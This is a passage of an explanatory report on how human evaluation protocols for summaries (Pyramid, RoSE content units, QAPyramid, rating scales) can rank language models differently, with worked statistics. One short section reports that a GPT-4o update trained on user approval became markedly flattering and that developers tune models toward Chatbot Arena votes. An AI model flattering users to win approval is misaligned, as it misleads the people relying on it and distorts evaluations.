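# Do Human Evaluation Protocols Rank Language Models Differently, and Do Annotators' General Preferences Explain Why?

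## How people's judgements become a ranking of systems

In human evaluation, people judge text produced by a computer system. Researchers use it to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and many translation and summarization tools, on tasks with no single correct answer, such as summarizing a news article. The judges, called annotators, may be crowd workers paid by the task, professional translators, doctors, or sometimes the researchers themselves. Researchers usually turn the annotators' judgements into a ranking of models, which they often treat as the gold standard for checking cheaper, automatic scores. But they can ask for judgements in many ways, which may produce different rankings.

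Take an invented news article. A town council has voted to close the town's only road bridge for eight months from March, because engineers found cracks in two of its piers. The repairs will cost £6 million. Drivers face a 20-mile detour, a free ferry will carry people on foot, and shop owners fear for their trade. Two systems summarize the article:

- Summary 1: "The council will close the town's only road bridge for eight months from March after engineers found cracks in two piers."
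- Summary 2: "Shop owners fear for their trade and drivers face a long detour when the town's bridge closes for repairs. The work will cost £9 million."

An annotator who sees only the summaries may well pick Summary 2, because it is livelier and nothing in the summaries shows that its price is wrong. If the same annotator is given the article and asked which summary covers the key points, they could reasonably pick Summary 1, because it includes the decision, the dates and the reason. An annotator who marks factual errors will find one in Summary 2 and none in Summary 1.

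Suppose a journalist had already summarized the article: "Shops fear losing trade when the bridge closes. Drivers must make a 20-mile detour; a free ferry will carry pedestrians." The journalist's summary contains five facts: the bridge will close, shops fear losing trade, drivers must make a detour, the detour is 20 miles long, and a free ferry will carry pedestrians. Summary 2 contains three of them and Summary 1 contains one. Summary 2 is ahead again despite its wrong price, because the journalist left out the price and so nobody checks it. All of these annotators were careful, but they answered different questions.

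### The choices inside a protocol

A protocol is the procedure of a human evaluation: what annotators see, what researchers ask them, how they answer, and how the answers become scores. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, divides the procedure into dozens of entries. Any of the choices recorded there could in principle change the result, though a few have most of the effect.

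Protocols differ in what they show annotators, who can judge an output alone, against its source (the article, in the bridge example), or against a reference, a text that researchers treat as a good answer and that a human usually wrote. Protocols also differ in the wording of the question. "Which of these texts do you prefer?" and "Which of these texts is more fluent?" make two different protocols even if everything else is the same, so the datasheet has a box for the exact wording. Many papers would leave that box empty. Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 recent papers that used human evaluation on longer generated texts, and only about half included the guidelines that annotators had received (*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 2026).

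Researchers also choose whether annotators judge a whole text, a single fact or a single error. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefer smaller units of judgement for questions of fact. They argue that fluent prose can influence annotators when they rate a summary's completeness from 1 to 5, but much less when they are asked whether one particular fact is present. However, annotators cannot judge some qualities, such as coherence, one fact at a time.

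The field also has no standard form for annotators' answers. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 26% of papers used a binary judgement such as yes or no, 22% a choice between two outputs, 22% a Likert scale (degrees of agreement with a statement), and 21% a numeric scale, with some papers using more than one. Researchers can average ratings of single outputs directly, but to rank systems from choices between outputs, they must turn the wins and losses into a win rate or feed them into a statistical model.

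The annotators are also part of the protocol. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) reran part of an English-to-Russian evaluation from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. They kept almost the same procedure but recruited annotators to a stricter standard and added examples to the guidelines. The new annotators marked 3.34 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 in the original evaluation, and the order of the systems changed. Changing the annotators does not always change the ranking this much. In the 1999 question-answering contest at TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search technology, the organisers found that a single judge ranked the systems almost exactly as a panel of three did.

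All these choices should serve a target quality, the property the evaluation is meant to measure. For summaries, this is often salience, which *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) defines as containing all and only the important information in the article. The datasheet divides target qualities into correctness, where one can state in advance what a perfect output would be (one with no grammatical errors, for example), and goodness, where one can only say which of two outputs is better. Most disputes about protocols concern goodness. An annotator asked about salience may partly report something else, such as a general preference, a liking for certain outputs that is unrelated to the article they summarize.

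### From single scores to an order of systems

After annotators score many outputs, researchers average each system's scores and rank the systems by those averages. The table below shows invented scores for four systems that each summarized the same three articles. One group of annotators rated every summary from 0 to 10 after reading the article. Another group counted how many of ten facts from a reference each summary contained.

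| System | Ratings, articles 1, 2, 3 | Average rating | Facts found, articles 1, 2, 3 | Average facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 4, 7, 4 | 5 |
| B | 6, 9, 6 | 7 | 8, 5, 5 | 6 |
| C | 7, 5, 6 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5, 1, 3 | 3 |

The order is A, B, C, D by average rating and B, A, C, D by facts found. Systems A and B form a ranking reversal, which is a pair whose order under one protocol is the opposite of their order under another. Every system has a lower number in the facts column, but this doesn't affect the ranking and may only mean that the count is a harsher scale. Reversals in real data can be far larger. In Liu and colleagues' study, known as RoSE after the benchmark it introduced, the model GPT-3 came first of four under two protocols and last under the other two.

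Two statistics describe how well a pair of rankings match. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The calculation multiplies each system's difference from the mean in one column by its difference from the mean in the other, adds up these products, and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. For the two average columns in the table, that is 4 / √(5 × 5), or 0.80.

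Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks only at order. It goes through every pair of systems and computes

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Four systems make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, A against B, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Researchers use a slightly adjusted formula when systems tie. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2. For the TREC judges, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives an average tau of 0.956, or about two reversed pairs in a hundred.

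Two sets of scores can have a high Pearson correlation and still order many pairs of systems differently, because a few clearly good or clearly bad systems can keep the correlation high even when the ones in the middle change places. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives an example with eleven German-to-English translation systems, where human scores and an automatic metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 but a tau of only 0.56. If there were no ties, 12 of the 55 pairs of systems were in opposite orders.

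The correlation also depends on whether scores are averaged before they are compared. The 0.80 above is a system-level correlation, which compares system averages. An item-level correlation compares scores on one article at a time and then averages the results over articles. In the invented table, the item-level Pearson correlations are −0.37, 0.59 and −0.17, with an average of about 0.02. So the two groups of annotators hardly agree about which summary of a given article is best, yet they broadly agree about the systems. Averaging scores over articles cancels much of the noise but not a taste that all the annotators share, because a shared taste raises the same systems' scores on every article.

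### Telling a real reversal from noise

Annotators disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier ratings. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. The usual measure of disagreement between people is Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several annotators, different types of answer and missing data, as *JudgeBlender* (2024) notes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, suppose two annotators each answer the same ten yes/no questions, differ on two, and give ten yeses and ten noes in total. They disagree 20% of the time, chance would produce about 53%, and alpha is 0.62. A high alpha doesn't show that annotators judged what the researchers meant to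 measure, because annotators who all favour the longer text will also agree.

The choice of articles is a second source of noise, since another hundred articles would have given somewhat different averages. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around an estimate. They often obtain it by bootstrapping, which means drawing articles at random from the set, allowing repeats, recomputing the result, and doing this about a thousand times. A 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) shows how uncertain a single correlation can be. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts two-word sequences shared with a reference, the 95% interval for its tau with human ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or very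 good.

The same team simulated running a human evaluation twice under the same protocol, with a new random sample of 100 articles each time. The two rankings agreed with a tau of roughly 0.8 to 0.85, which means that nearly one pair of systems in ten changed order. This is the baseline for any claim that two protocols disagree, because chance alone would produce a few swaps among closely ranked systems.

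Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagine two dialogue systems, of which 65% of all people prefer the second. A study that asks 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while a study that asks 25 has about a 30% chance. When a small study does find a significant difference, it is more likely than a large one to exaggerate the difference or get its direction wrong, and an error in direction looks exactly like a ranking reversal.

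Distinguishing systems of similar quality requires many judged samples. For pairs of summarizers 1 to 2 points apart on an automatic score, Liu and colleagues estimated a statistical power of about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. Researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. The papers that Mei and colleagues read had a median of 170 judged samples and three annotators, and none used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

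### What depends on the order

Most obviously, people's judgements affect which model is called better. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics and warned that these might favour systems that use automatic scores to pick their translations. It said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation and replace the preliminary one. For chatbots, the equivalent authority in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes it as the go-to leaderboard for ranking AI systems.

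People also use human rankings to decide which automatic metrics to trust, and those metrics then score far more outputs than annotators could read. WMT (2026) ranks metrics by how well their scores correlate with human ones, so changing the human protocol can change how good a metric appears. In Liu and colleagues' data, ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference, had a system-level tau of 0.84 with human ratings of similarity to the reference. Its tau was −0.21 with ratings that annotators gave after reading the article instead of the reference. The same problem applies to language models that act as judges, since researchers commonly validate them against human scores too.

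Finally, developers train models towards whatever people reward. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and estimates that training on even limited Arena data can bring relative gains of up to 112% on a test set of similar questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare company account of how training on people's approval can go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, that made the model markedly more flattering. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

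## Counting the facts a summary shares with a reference

Content-unit matching is one way to keep annotators' tastes out of an evaluation, because it leaves them very little to judge. Somebody first splits a reference summary into short facts, called content units. Annotators then mark each fact as present in or absent from a system's output, and the output's score is the share of facts present. They don't judge whether the output is well written, or even whether it is a good summary. The count of the journalist's five facts about the bridge was a small example of this method.

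### From expert pyramids to crowd workers

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the best-known version, the Pyramid method, in 2004. People summarize the same text differently, and Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown explain in a later article, *The Pyramid Method*, that summaries with different content can be equally good. The method therefore collects several references and gives more weight to the facts that more of them share.

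In each reference, experts mark every stretch of text that expresses a fact. They merge stretches that express the same fact into one unit, whose weight is the number of references that contain it. Few facts appear in every reference and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

Suppose four journalists had summarized the bridge article. All four mention the closure, three mention the cracks, two the detour and one the shop owners' fears, so these facts have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A system summary with the closure and the cracks scores 7. One with the detour and the shop owners' fears scores 3, although it also contains two facts. The experts then normalize these totals and average them over the topics.

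This takes trained people a long time. For the 2005 and 2006 rounds of DUC, a summarization contest, experts extracted an average of 105 weighted units per topic. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) used crowd workers instead, in a version now known as LitePyramid. Two workers each copied eight short facts out of every reference. After filtering out duplicates and overlong sentences, the team had about 51 units per topic from four references, and sampled 32 of them. The team skipped the merging and weighting because a fact found in several references is more likely to be sampled anyway, and may be sampled more than once. Five workers checked each unit against each system's summary. The team discarded the answers of workers who often disagreed with the rest, then took a majority vote, counting a unit as absent if the vote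 was tied.

On the 2006 data, LitePyramid's system scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the experts' Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for scores based on one overall expert mark per summary. On the 2005 data, both correlations were 0.81. Shapira and colleagues also repeated the checking stage for eight systems, whose scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% in an earlier crowdsourced experiment that used overall marks. LitePyramid is therefore a fairly stable and cheap substitute for the original. But Pyramid scores also count reference facts, so the correlations don't show whether reference facts are the right thing to count. For some topics, the 32 sampled units missed important information, and systems that had included it got no credit for it.

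### RoSE's atomic content units

For RoSE, Liu and colleagues kept the yes-or-no check but used one reference per text and all of that reference's units. Each unit, which they call an atomic content unit (ACU), holds a single fact and just enough context to make sense. The person writing the units starts from the subject of a sentence's main clause and writes one unit for the clause's main information. Each further fact gets its own unit, with names replacing descriptions. For example, a sentence in which the "Arsenal goalkeeper" clatters a player called Oscar inside the box becomes four units: David Ospina clattered Oscar, Ospina plays for Arsenal, Ospina is a goalkeeper, and the clash occurred inside the box.

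The researchers wrote all the units themselves, which took two to five minutes per reference and about 150 hours in total. This is the slow step, but it is done only once per reference because they can reuse the units for any new system. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test did the matching. They could see the reference so that they would know what each unit referred to.

The sentence about the goalkeeper comes from a reference on a football match between Chelsea and Arsenal. That reference yielded nine units. The table gives the annotators' marks for two summaries of the same article. BRIO is a summarizer trained on references from the same dataset, while GPT-3 followed an instruction without such training.

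| Unit | In BRIO's summary? | In GPT-3's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina clashed with Oscar | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina clattered Oscar | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina plays for Arsenal | Yes | No |
| Ospina is a goalkeeper | Yes | No |
| The clash was inside the box | No | No |
| Oscar is Brazilian | Yes | No |
| Oscar went off at half-time | Yes | No |
| Didier Drogba replaced Oscar | No | No |

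BRIO's summary contains seven of the nine units and GPT-3's contains three, so Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.77 and 0.33. Yet annotators who had read the article but not the reference gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 out of 5 and BRIO's 3.33.

GPT-3's summary has plenty of information, including Oscar's possible concussion and the opinion of television pundits that the collision deserved a penalty, or even a red card. Those two details don't count because they aren't in the reference. The details GPT-3 left out are mostly names and descriptions of the players, along with the timing of the substitution.

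Some of the marks are debatable too. In GPT-3's summary, Oscar collides with an unnamed "opposing goalkeeper" in a match against Arsenal. The annotators accepted this as a clash with David Ospina, but rejected the units about Ospina being a goalkeeper and playing for Arsenal. If they had accepted those as well, GPT-3 would have scored five out of nine, or 0.56. Judging whether a summary contains one small fact is easier than marking the whole summary out of five, but annotators still have to decide how much a reader may infer.

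### The raw score and the length penalty

The raw ACU score is the share of units that annotators found:

raw score = units present in the output / all units from the reference

It measures recall, meaning how much of the wanted content a summary includes. Adding a sentence can raise the raw score and can never lower it. Somebody who handed in the whole article as its own summary would do extremely well. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute a normalized score, which penalizes summaries longer than the reference:

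normalized score = raw score × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α))

Here |s| and |r| are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and α controls how harsh the penalty is. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the minimum is 0, exp(0) is 1 and the score doesn't change. On CNN/DailyMail, the news dataset that supplied the football example, α is 2. A summary 1.5 times as long as its reference then has an exponent of (1 − 1.5)/2, or −0.25, and keeps about 78% of its raw score.

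The football reference has 29 words, BRIO's summary has 44 and GPT-3's has 58. Normalizing for length reduces BRIO's score to 77% of its original value and GPT-3's, whose summary is exactly twice as long as the reference, to 61%. The normalized scores are about 0.60 for BRIO and 0.20 for GPT-3.

Liu and colleagues chose α by searching for the value at which normalized scores no longer correlated with length, rather than by deciding how heavily to penalize extra length. The search gave 5 on XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries, and 0.5 on SamSum, a dataset of chat conversations. So a summary 1.5 times as long as its reference keeps 90% of its score on XSum but only 37% on SamSum.

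The penalty can change a ranking even though every annotator's mark stays the same. On XSum, the published raw and normalized averages put the eight systems in the same order. On SamSum, 5 of the 28 pairs of systems change places, and MV-BART drops from second to fourth. A reported disagreement between two protocols may therefore depend on which version of the ACU score was used.

### Agreement about a checklist

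RoSE is very large for a human evaluation, with about 22,000 summary-level annotations drawn from some 50,000 individual judgements. The test data cover 12 systems on CNN/DailyMail, 8 on XSum and 8 on SamSum, or 28 in all, counting a model once for each dataset it appears on. Each test set has 500 texts, and three annotators checked every summary. The other 8,000 annotations, with one annotator each, come from a separate part of CNN/DailyMail and are meant for training automatic metrics.

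The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75. Alpha was 0.66 for crowd workers in RealSumm and 0.49 in SummEval, two earlier collections of judgements about summaries. RealSumm is the closer comparison because its annotators also checked content units, whereas SummEval's rated whole summaries. When workers from RoSE's own pool scored whole summaries for similarity to the reference, their alpha was only 0.27. Judging small units seems to be what makes people agree.

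But a high alpha shows only that the workers applied the checklist in the same way, and they had no say in what was on it. Liu and colleagues warn that high agreement does not necessarily mean the annotations are correct.

The checklist also depends on who writes it. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may be "impossible to provide a practical definition of atomic facts". They trained on shared guidelines and corrected each other's early work, and then one person wrote the units for each reference. Having several people write units for the same references in a pilot made no large difference to how well the workers agreed at the matching stage. This is reassuring about consistency, but the systems' scores could still depend on who wrote the units.

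The football example suggests that subjective choices in the units can bias a comparison, although the researchers argue that they can't because every system is scored against the same list. Three of the example's nine units (Ospina plays for Arsenal, Ospina is a goalkeeper, Oscar is Brazilian) exist only because the writer of the reference used "Arsenal goalkeeper" and "Brazilian" to avoid repeating names. BRIO's summary contains all three, and the annotators found none in GPT-3's. If the person writing the units had left these three out as background, BRIO would have scored 0.67 and GPT-3 0.50 on the remaining six, and the gap between them would have shrunk from 0.44 to 0.17. Choices like this may largely cancel out over 500 articles, but they won't if one kind of system regularly includes such details and another omits them.

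Weights would have helped here, because four people summarizing that match would probably all have mentioned the penalty decision, and few of them Oscar's nationality. A Pyramid score would therefore have favoured the first fact. With a single reference there is no overlap between references to count, so the ACU score gives a footballer's nationality the same value as the main event. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference from the original method and leave weighting to future work. They defend the protocol as a measure of how much content two texts share. It measures salience only if the reference contains the right content, which is often doubtful for datasets of this kind.

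An invented quotation that matches nothing in the reference, like the wrong price in the bridge example, does not lower the raw score. It lowers the normalized score as much as a useful extra fact of the same length would, because the penalty depends only on the number of words.

### Question–answer pairs in place of free-form facts

In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem of defining a unit. They also object that units are scored all or nothing. In one of their examples, the reference yields the ACU that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine. A system's summary says that the vaccine took 30 years to develop but not who developed it, so it gets no credit, even though it includes part of the fact.

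Their method borrows from semantic role labelling, which works out who did what to whom, when and where. Software finds the verbs in a reference, about 7.6 on average. For each verb, one crowd worker writes up to five questions that the sentence answers. The vaccine sentence gives pairs such as "Who developed something? A British firm" and "What did someone develop? The vaccine". Two other workers judge whether each question is valid and answer it themselves, and the researchers keep only pairs that both accept. Other annotators then decide, as in RoSE, which pairs a system's summary contains, and the score is the share it contains. The example summary would now earn credit for the second pair but not the first.

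On the 500 CNN/DailyMail articles that RoSE used, this produced 8,652 pairs, about 17 per reference compared with 11 ACUs. Zhang and colleagues then had annotators check the outputs of ten systems on 50 of those articles. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb, so partial credit is often relevant.

Annotators agreed on whether pairs were present about as well as RoSE's annotators had on ACUs, with an alpha of 0.74. The two workers who checked each question agreed with each other in 90.7% of cases, and in 89.7% both judged the question valid. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that writing units is now standardized and reproducible. The question-checking figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they imply that both workers rejected the same question only about 1% of the time and split about 9% of the time. Two people who accept nearly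 everything will usually agree by chance, and alpha for those figures would be only about 0.13. The workers found few bad questions and hardly agreed on which ones were bad. Because only one person wrote the questions for each verb, the study also did not test whether a second writer would have produced the same list.

Because units are tied to verbs, facts that a reference expresses through nouns or adjectives can also be missed, and one piece of information can be counted several times if it is attached to several verbs. References in headline style sometimes have no verb, and the researchers had to write pairs by hand for about ten summaries that had fewer than five. They also removed duplicates by hand, which affected about 10% of the data.

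For the five systems that both protocols covered, the QAPyramid and ACU rankings had a tau of 0.80, meaning they disagreed on the order of one of the ten pairs. For single summaries, the tau was 0.44. Five systems and 50 articles give only a rough indication, but the definition of a unit seems to matter more for judging one summary than for ranking systems.

The length penalty made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that RoSE's formula relies on longer summaries containing more of the reference's content, which isn't the case when a language model gets stuck repeating a sentence. They therefore multiply the score by the share of the summary that isn't repetition, and base the length penalty only on the non-repeated text. These penalties moved the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from fourth of the ten systems, with 0.54, to last, with 0.40. Its summaries averaged 273 tokens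 (words or pieces of words), against 58 for the references. GPT-4 fell from 0.55 to 0.46, while BRIO fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

They also had to refit α and got 6, whereas Liu and colleagues had used 2 on the same dataset. With the new value, a summary 1.5 times as long as its reference and with no repetition keeps 92% of its score instead of 78%. The fitted penalty depends on the set of systems and the kind of unit, so normalized scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

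## Four protocols applied to the same summaries

When Zhang and colleagues redefined the content unit, the new ranking differed from the old one on only one pair of systems in ten, but annotators were still looking for a reference's facts in a summary. Liu and colleagues varied the task more. For 100 of RoSE's 500 CNN/DailyMail test articles, they collected judgements of the same summaries under four protocols, including the ACU check. The articles, summaries and pool of workers stayed the same, so any difference between the rankings comes from the protocols or from chance.

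### What the annotators saw and answered

| Protocol | Shown with the summary | Question, in paraphrase | Answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Nothing | Imagine that this text summarizes a longer news article. How good a summary is it? | 1 to 5 | 0.35 |
| Ref-free | The article | How well does the summary capture the article's key points? Does it have all the important ones and nothing else? | 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
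| Ref-based | The reference | How similar is the information in the two summaries, whatever words they use? | 1 to 5 | 0.27 |
| ACU | The reference and its list of units | Does the summary contain this fact? | Yes or no, for each unit | 0.75 |

Ref-free and Ref-based both measure salience. Under Ref-free, annotators decide what is important from the article, while under Ref-based they rely on the reference. Prior can't measure whether a summary covers the article, because annotators don't see the article. Liu and colleagues included it to find out which summaries people prefer without that comparison.

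Three workers scored each summary, all from the pool that had passed the ACU qualification test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. For the three rating protocols, a worker saw all the systems' summaries of one article in a single task and scored each one. This makes the ratings partly comparative, since a mediocre summary may look better next to poor ones. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) reports cases in which people's preference between the same two models flipped depending on the context in which they chose.

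Annotators agreed most about overall quality when they saw only the summaries. Their alpha was 0.35, compared with 0.22 for annotators who also had the article. Perhaps those with the article also disagreed about what mattered in it. Both figures are low next to the 0.75 for the ACU check, although that figure comes from the whole benchmark, not just these 100 articles.

The experiment can show that whole protocols produce different rankings, but it is less good at showing which part of a protocol is responsible. Prior and Ref-free differ both in whether annotators have the article and in the question, because only Ref-free annotators had to think about key points. Separating the two effects would require asking people who had read the article the general question, "how good is this summary?" Ref-free and Ref-based also differ in both the text annotators see and the question. Only Ref-based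 and ACU come close to a clean comparison, since annotators use the same reference for both and mainly the size of the unit changes.

### How the rankings of twelve systems compare

The main comparison covers twelve language models, including BRIO and BART, that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on CNN/DailyMail articles and their reference summaries. Two of the twelve, MatchSum and BRIO-Ext, pick out sentences from the article instead of writing new ones.

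The table gives Pearson correlations for every pair of protocols. Liu and colleagues used the normalized ACU score because the other protocols should also penalize unnecessary content. The intervals are approximate and were calculated for this report from their figures.

| Protocols compared | System-level correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Item-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and Ref-free | 0.926 | 0.75 to 0.98 | 0.526 |
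| Ref-based and ACU | 0.762 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.355 |
| Prior and ACU | 0.048 | −0.54 to 0.61 | 0.082 |
| Prior and Ref-based | −0.061 | −0.61 to 0.53 | 0.056 |
| Ref-free and ACU | −0.093 | −0.63 to 0.51 | 0.075 |
| Ref-free and Ref-based | −0.247 | −0.72 to 0.38 | 0.070 |

The protocols fall into two groups. People who had read the article scored the systems almost exactly as people who hadn't, and the two protocols that use a reference also broadly agree. There is no visible relation between the two groups' scores. A system's Ref-free average is almost useless for predicting its ACU score, even though researchers use both as measures of salience.

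The intervals come from a standard method, the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The transformed correlation, z, has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of systems. With twelve systems the standard error is 1/3, so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/3, or z ± 0.65. For the correlation of 0.926, z is 1.63 and the interval runs from 0.98 to 2.28, which corresponds to correlations from 0.75 to 0.98. For −0.247, z is −0.25 and the interval runs from −0.91 to 0.40, which corresponds to correlations from −0.72 to 0.38.

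Liu and colleagues describe the correlation between Ref-free and Ref-based as negative in their discussion and as near zero in their list of findings. Near zero is the safer reading, because the interval includes zero and moderate correlations in either direction. The data therefore don't show that people who read the article prefer the systems that resemble the reference least. But they do rule out close agreement, because the top of the interval, 0.38, is far below 0.75, the bottom of the interval for Prior and Ref-free.

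Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the twelve systems as independent draws from a larger population of summarizers. Several of the systems are related, so they provide less information than twelve unrelated ones would. SimCLS chooses among candidate summaries generated by BART, the study's version of CLIFF is built on BART, and BRIO-Ext chooses among candidates from MatchSum.

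Careless rating alone doesn't explain the near-zero correlations. The Ref-free averages correlate at 0.926 with the Prior averages, which came from separate judgements, and the Ref-based averages correlate at 0.762 with ACU scores. Averages that were mostly noise would not correlate this strongly with anything. The Ref-free and Ref-based averages therefore seem to measure different things, each fairly consistently.

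### Length and copied wording

Summary length is the most obvious possible explanation for the split between the two groups of protocols. The twelve systems' summaries vary considerably in length. GLOBAL's average 55.5 words, BRIO's average 69.6, and some systems' are longer still. At system level, average length had a correlation of 0.833 with Prior scores, 0.875 with Ref-free scores, −0.550 with Ref-based scores and −0.296 with normalized ACU scores. Even with only twelve systems, the two positive correlations are clearly above zero (the interval for 0.875 is 0.60 to 0.96), but the intervals for both negative correlations include zero.

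A partial correlation estimates how two sets of scores would be related among systems of equal length. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with length, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

This changes the correlation between Ref-free and Ref-based from −0.247 to 0.58, and between Prior and Ref-based from −0.061 to 0.86. Among systems that write equally long summaries, people who saw only the summaries and people who compared them with a reference would apparently have favoured much the same systems. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether longer summaries are better.

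With so few systems, this is only a rough estimate. The interval for the 0.58 runs from −0.03 to 0.88, although the one for the 0.86 stays above 0.5. Nobody deliberately varied length, so controlling for it also removes the effect of anything that tends to go with length in these particular systems. It also isn't obvious that length should be removed, since a longer summary has room for more key points. On individual summaries across all 500 articles, the raw ACU score does rise with length, with a correlation of 0.315, so annotators who gave long summaries high marks for coverage may sometimes have been right. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting length as a separate aspect of quality, which would let readers decide how long they want summaries to be.

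For normalized ACU scores, the item-level correlation with length, −0.007, only reflects how the researchers tuned the penalty. The tuning did not fix the system-level correlation, which was −0.296 on 100 articles and 0.087 when Liu and colleagues used all 500 with the same systems and protocol. This change suggests that a modest correlation between twelve averages is weak evidence.

The two groups of protocols also differ in how their rankings relate to copying. Liu and colleagues' roughly fifty automatic measures include the share of a summary's two-word sequences that don't occur in the article, which is high for systems that rephrase and low for systems that copy. Ranking the twelve systems by this share gives a tau of 0.87 with the Ref-based ranking and 0.64 with the ACU ranking, but −0.06 with Prior and −0.27 with Ref-free.

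The measure behind the 0.87 doesn't use the reference at all, yet it predicted which systems people would find similar to the references as well as any of the other fifty or so measures did, including those designed to detect similarity. For individual summaries it was nearly useless, with a tau of 0.09, so annotators weren't rewarding rephrasing as such when they compared summaries of one article. More likely, systems that copy whole sentences did badly against references that a person had condensed, while readers without a reference had no particular reason to rate those systems lower. A ranking of twelve systems can thus depend heavily on a few broad differences between types of system.

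### Judgements of single summaries

All the correlations are weaker at item level, which compares summaries of the same article. The correlation between Prior and Ref-free scores falls from 0.926 to 0.526, and the one between Ref-based and ACU scores falls from 0.762 to 0.355. Length had an item-level correlation of 0.431 with Prior scores, 0.545 with Ref-free scores and −0.107 with Ref-based scores.

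Some of this drop is inevitable, because each score is an average of only three people who often disagreed. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average from that of a single annotator. If alpha serves as a rough measure of the latter, an average over three annotators has a reliability of

3α / (1 + 2α),

which comes to about 0.61 for Prior, 0.46 for Ref-free and 0.53 for Ref-based. Random error limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate, even when both measure exactly the same quality. The limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Prior and Ref-free, that is about 0.53.

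The observed correlation was 0.526. By this estimate, the scores from people who had the article and people who didn't were as similar as they could be given the noise in them. The estimate is rough because alpha also reflects differences between articles, which the item-level correlation leaves out. Still, it suggests that the correlation fell from 0.926 to 0.526 mostly because of noise that averaging over 100 articles removes.

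The same can't be said of Ref-free and Ref-based, whose observed item-level correlation is 0.070 against a limit of about 0.49. That correlation is very slightly positive, whereas the system-level one was negative, which is another reason not to describe the two protocols as opposed.

A reversal on one text may reflect only a small difference in scoring. For the article about the Chelsea–Arsenal match, GPT-3's summary averaged 3.66 and BRIO's 3.33 under Prior, and the scores were reversed under Ref-based. With three annotators, one person giving one summary an extra point is enough to create a gap of that size.

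### GPT-3 moves from first to last

GPT-3's football summary comes from a second set of ratings, in which Liu and colleagues compared two of the fine-tuned systems, BRIO and BART, with two models that followed an instruction to summarize. These were T0, which had been trained on many tasks, including summarization, and a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained this version on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that people had scored highly. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, those outputs had scored 7 out of 7. So people's approval had helped shape the model before RoSE's annotators saw its summaries.

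| System | Average length in words | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | ACU (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |

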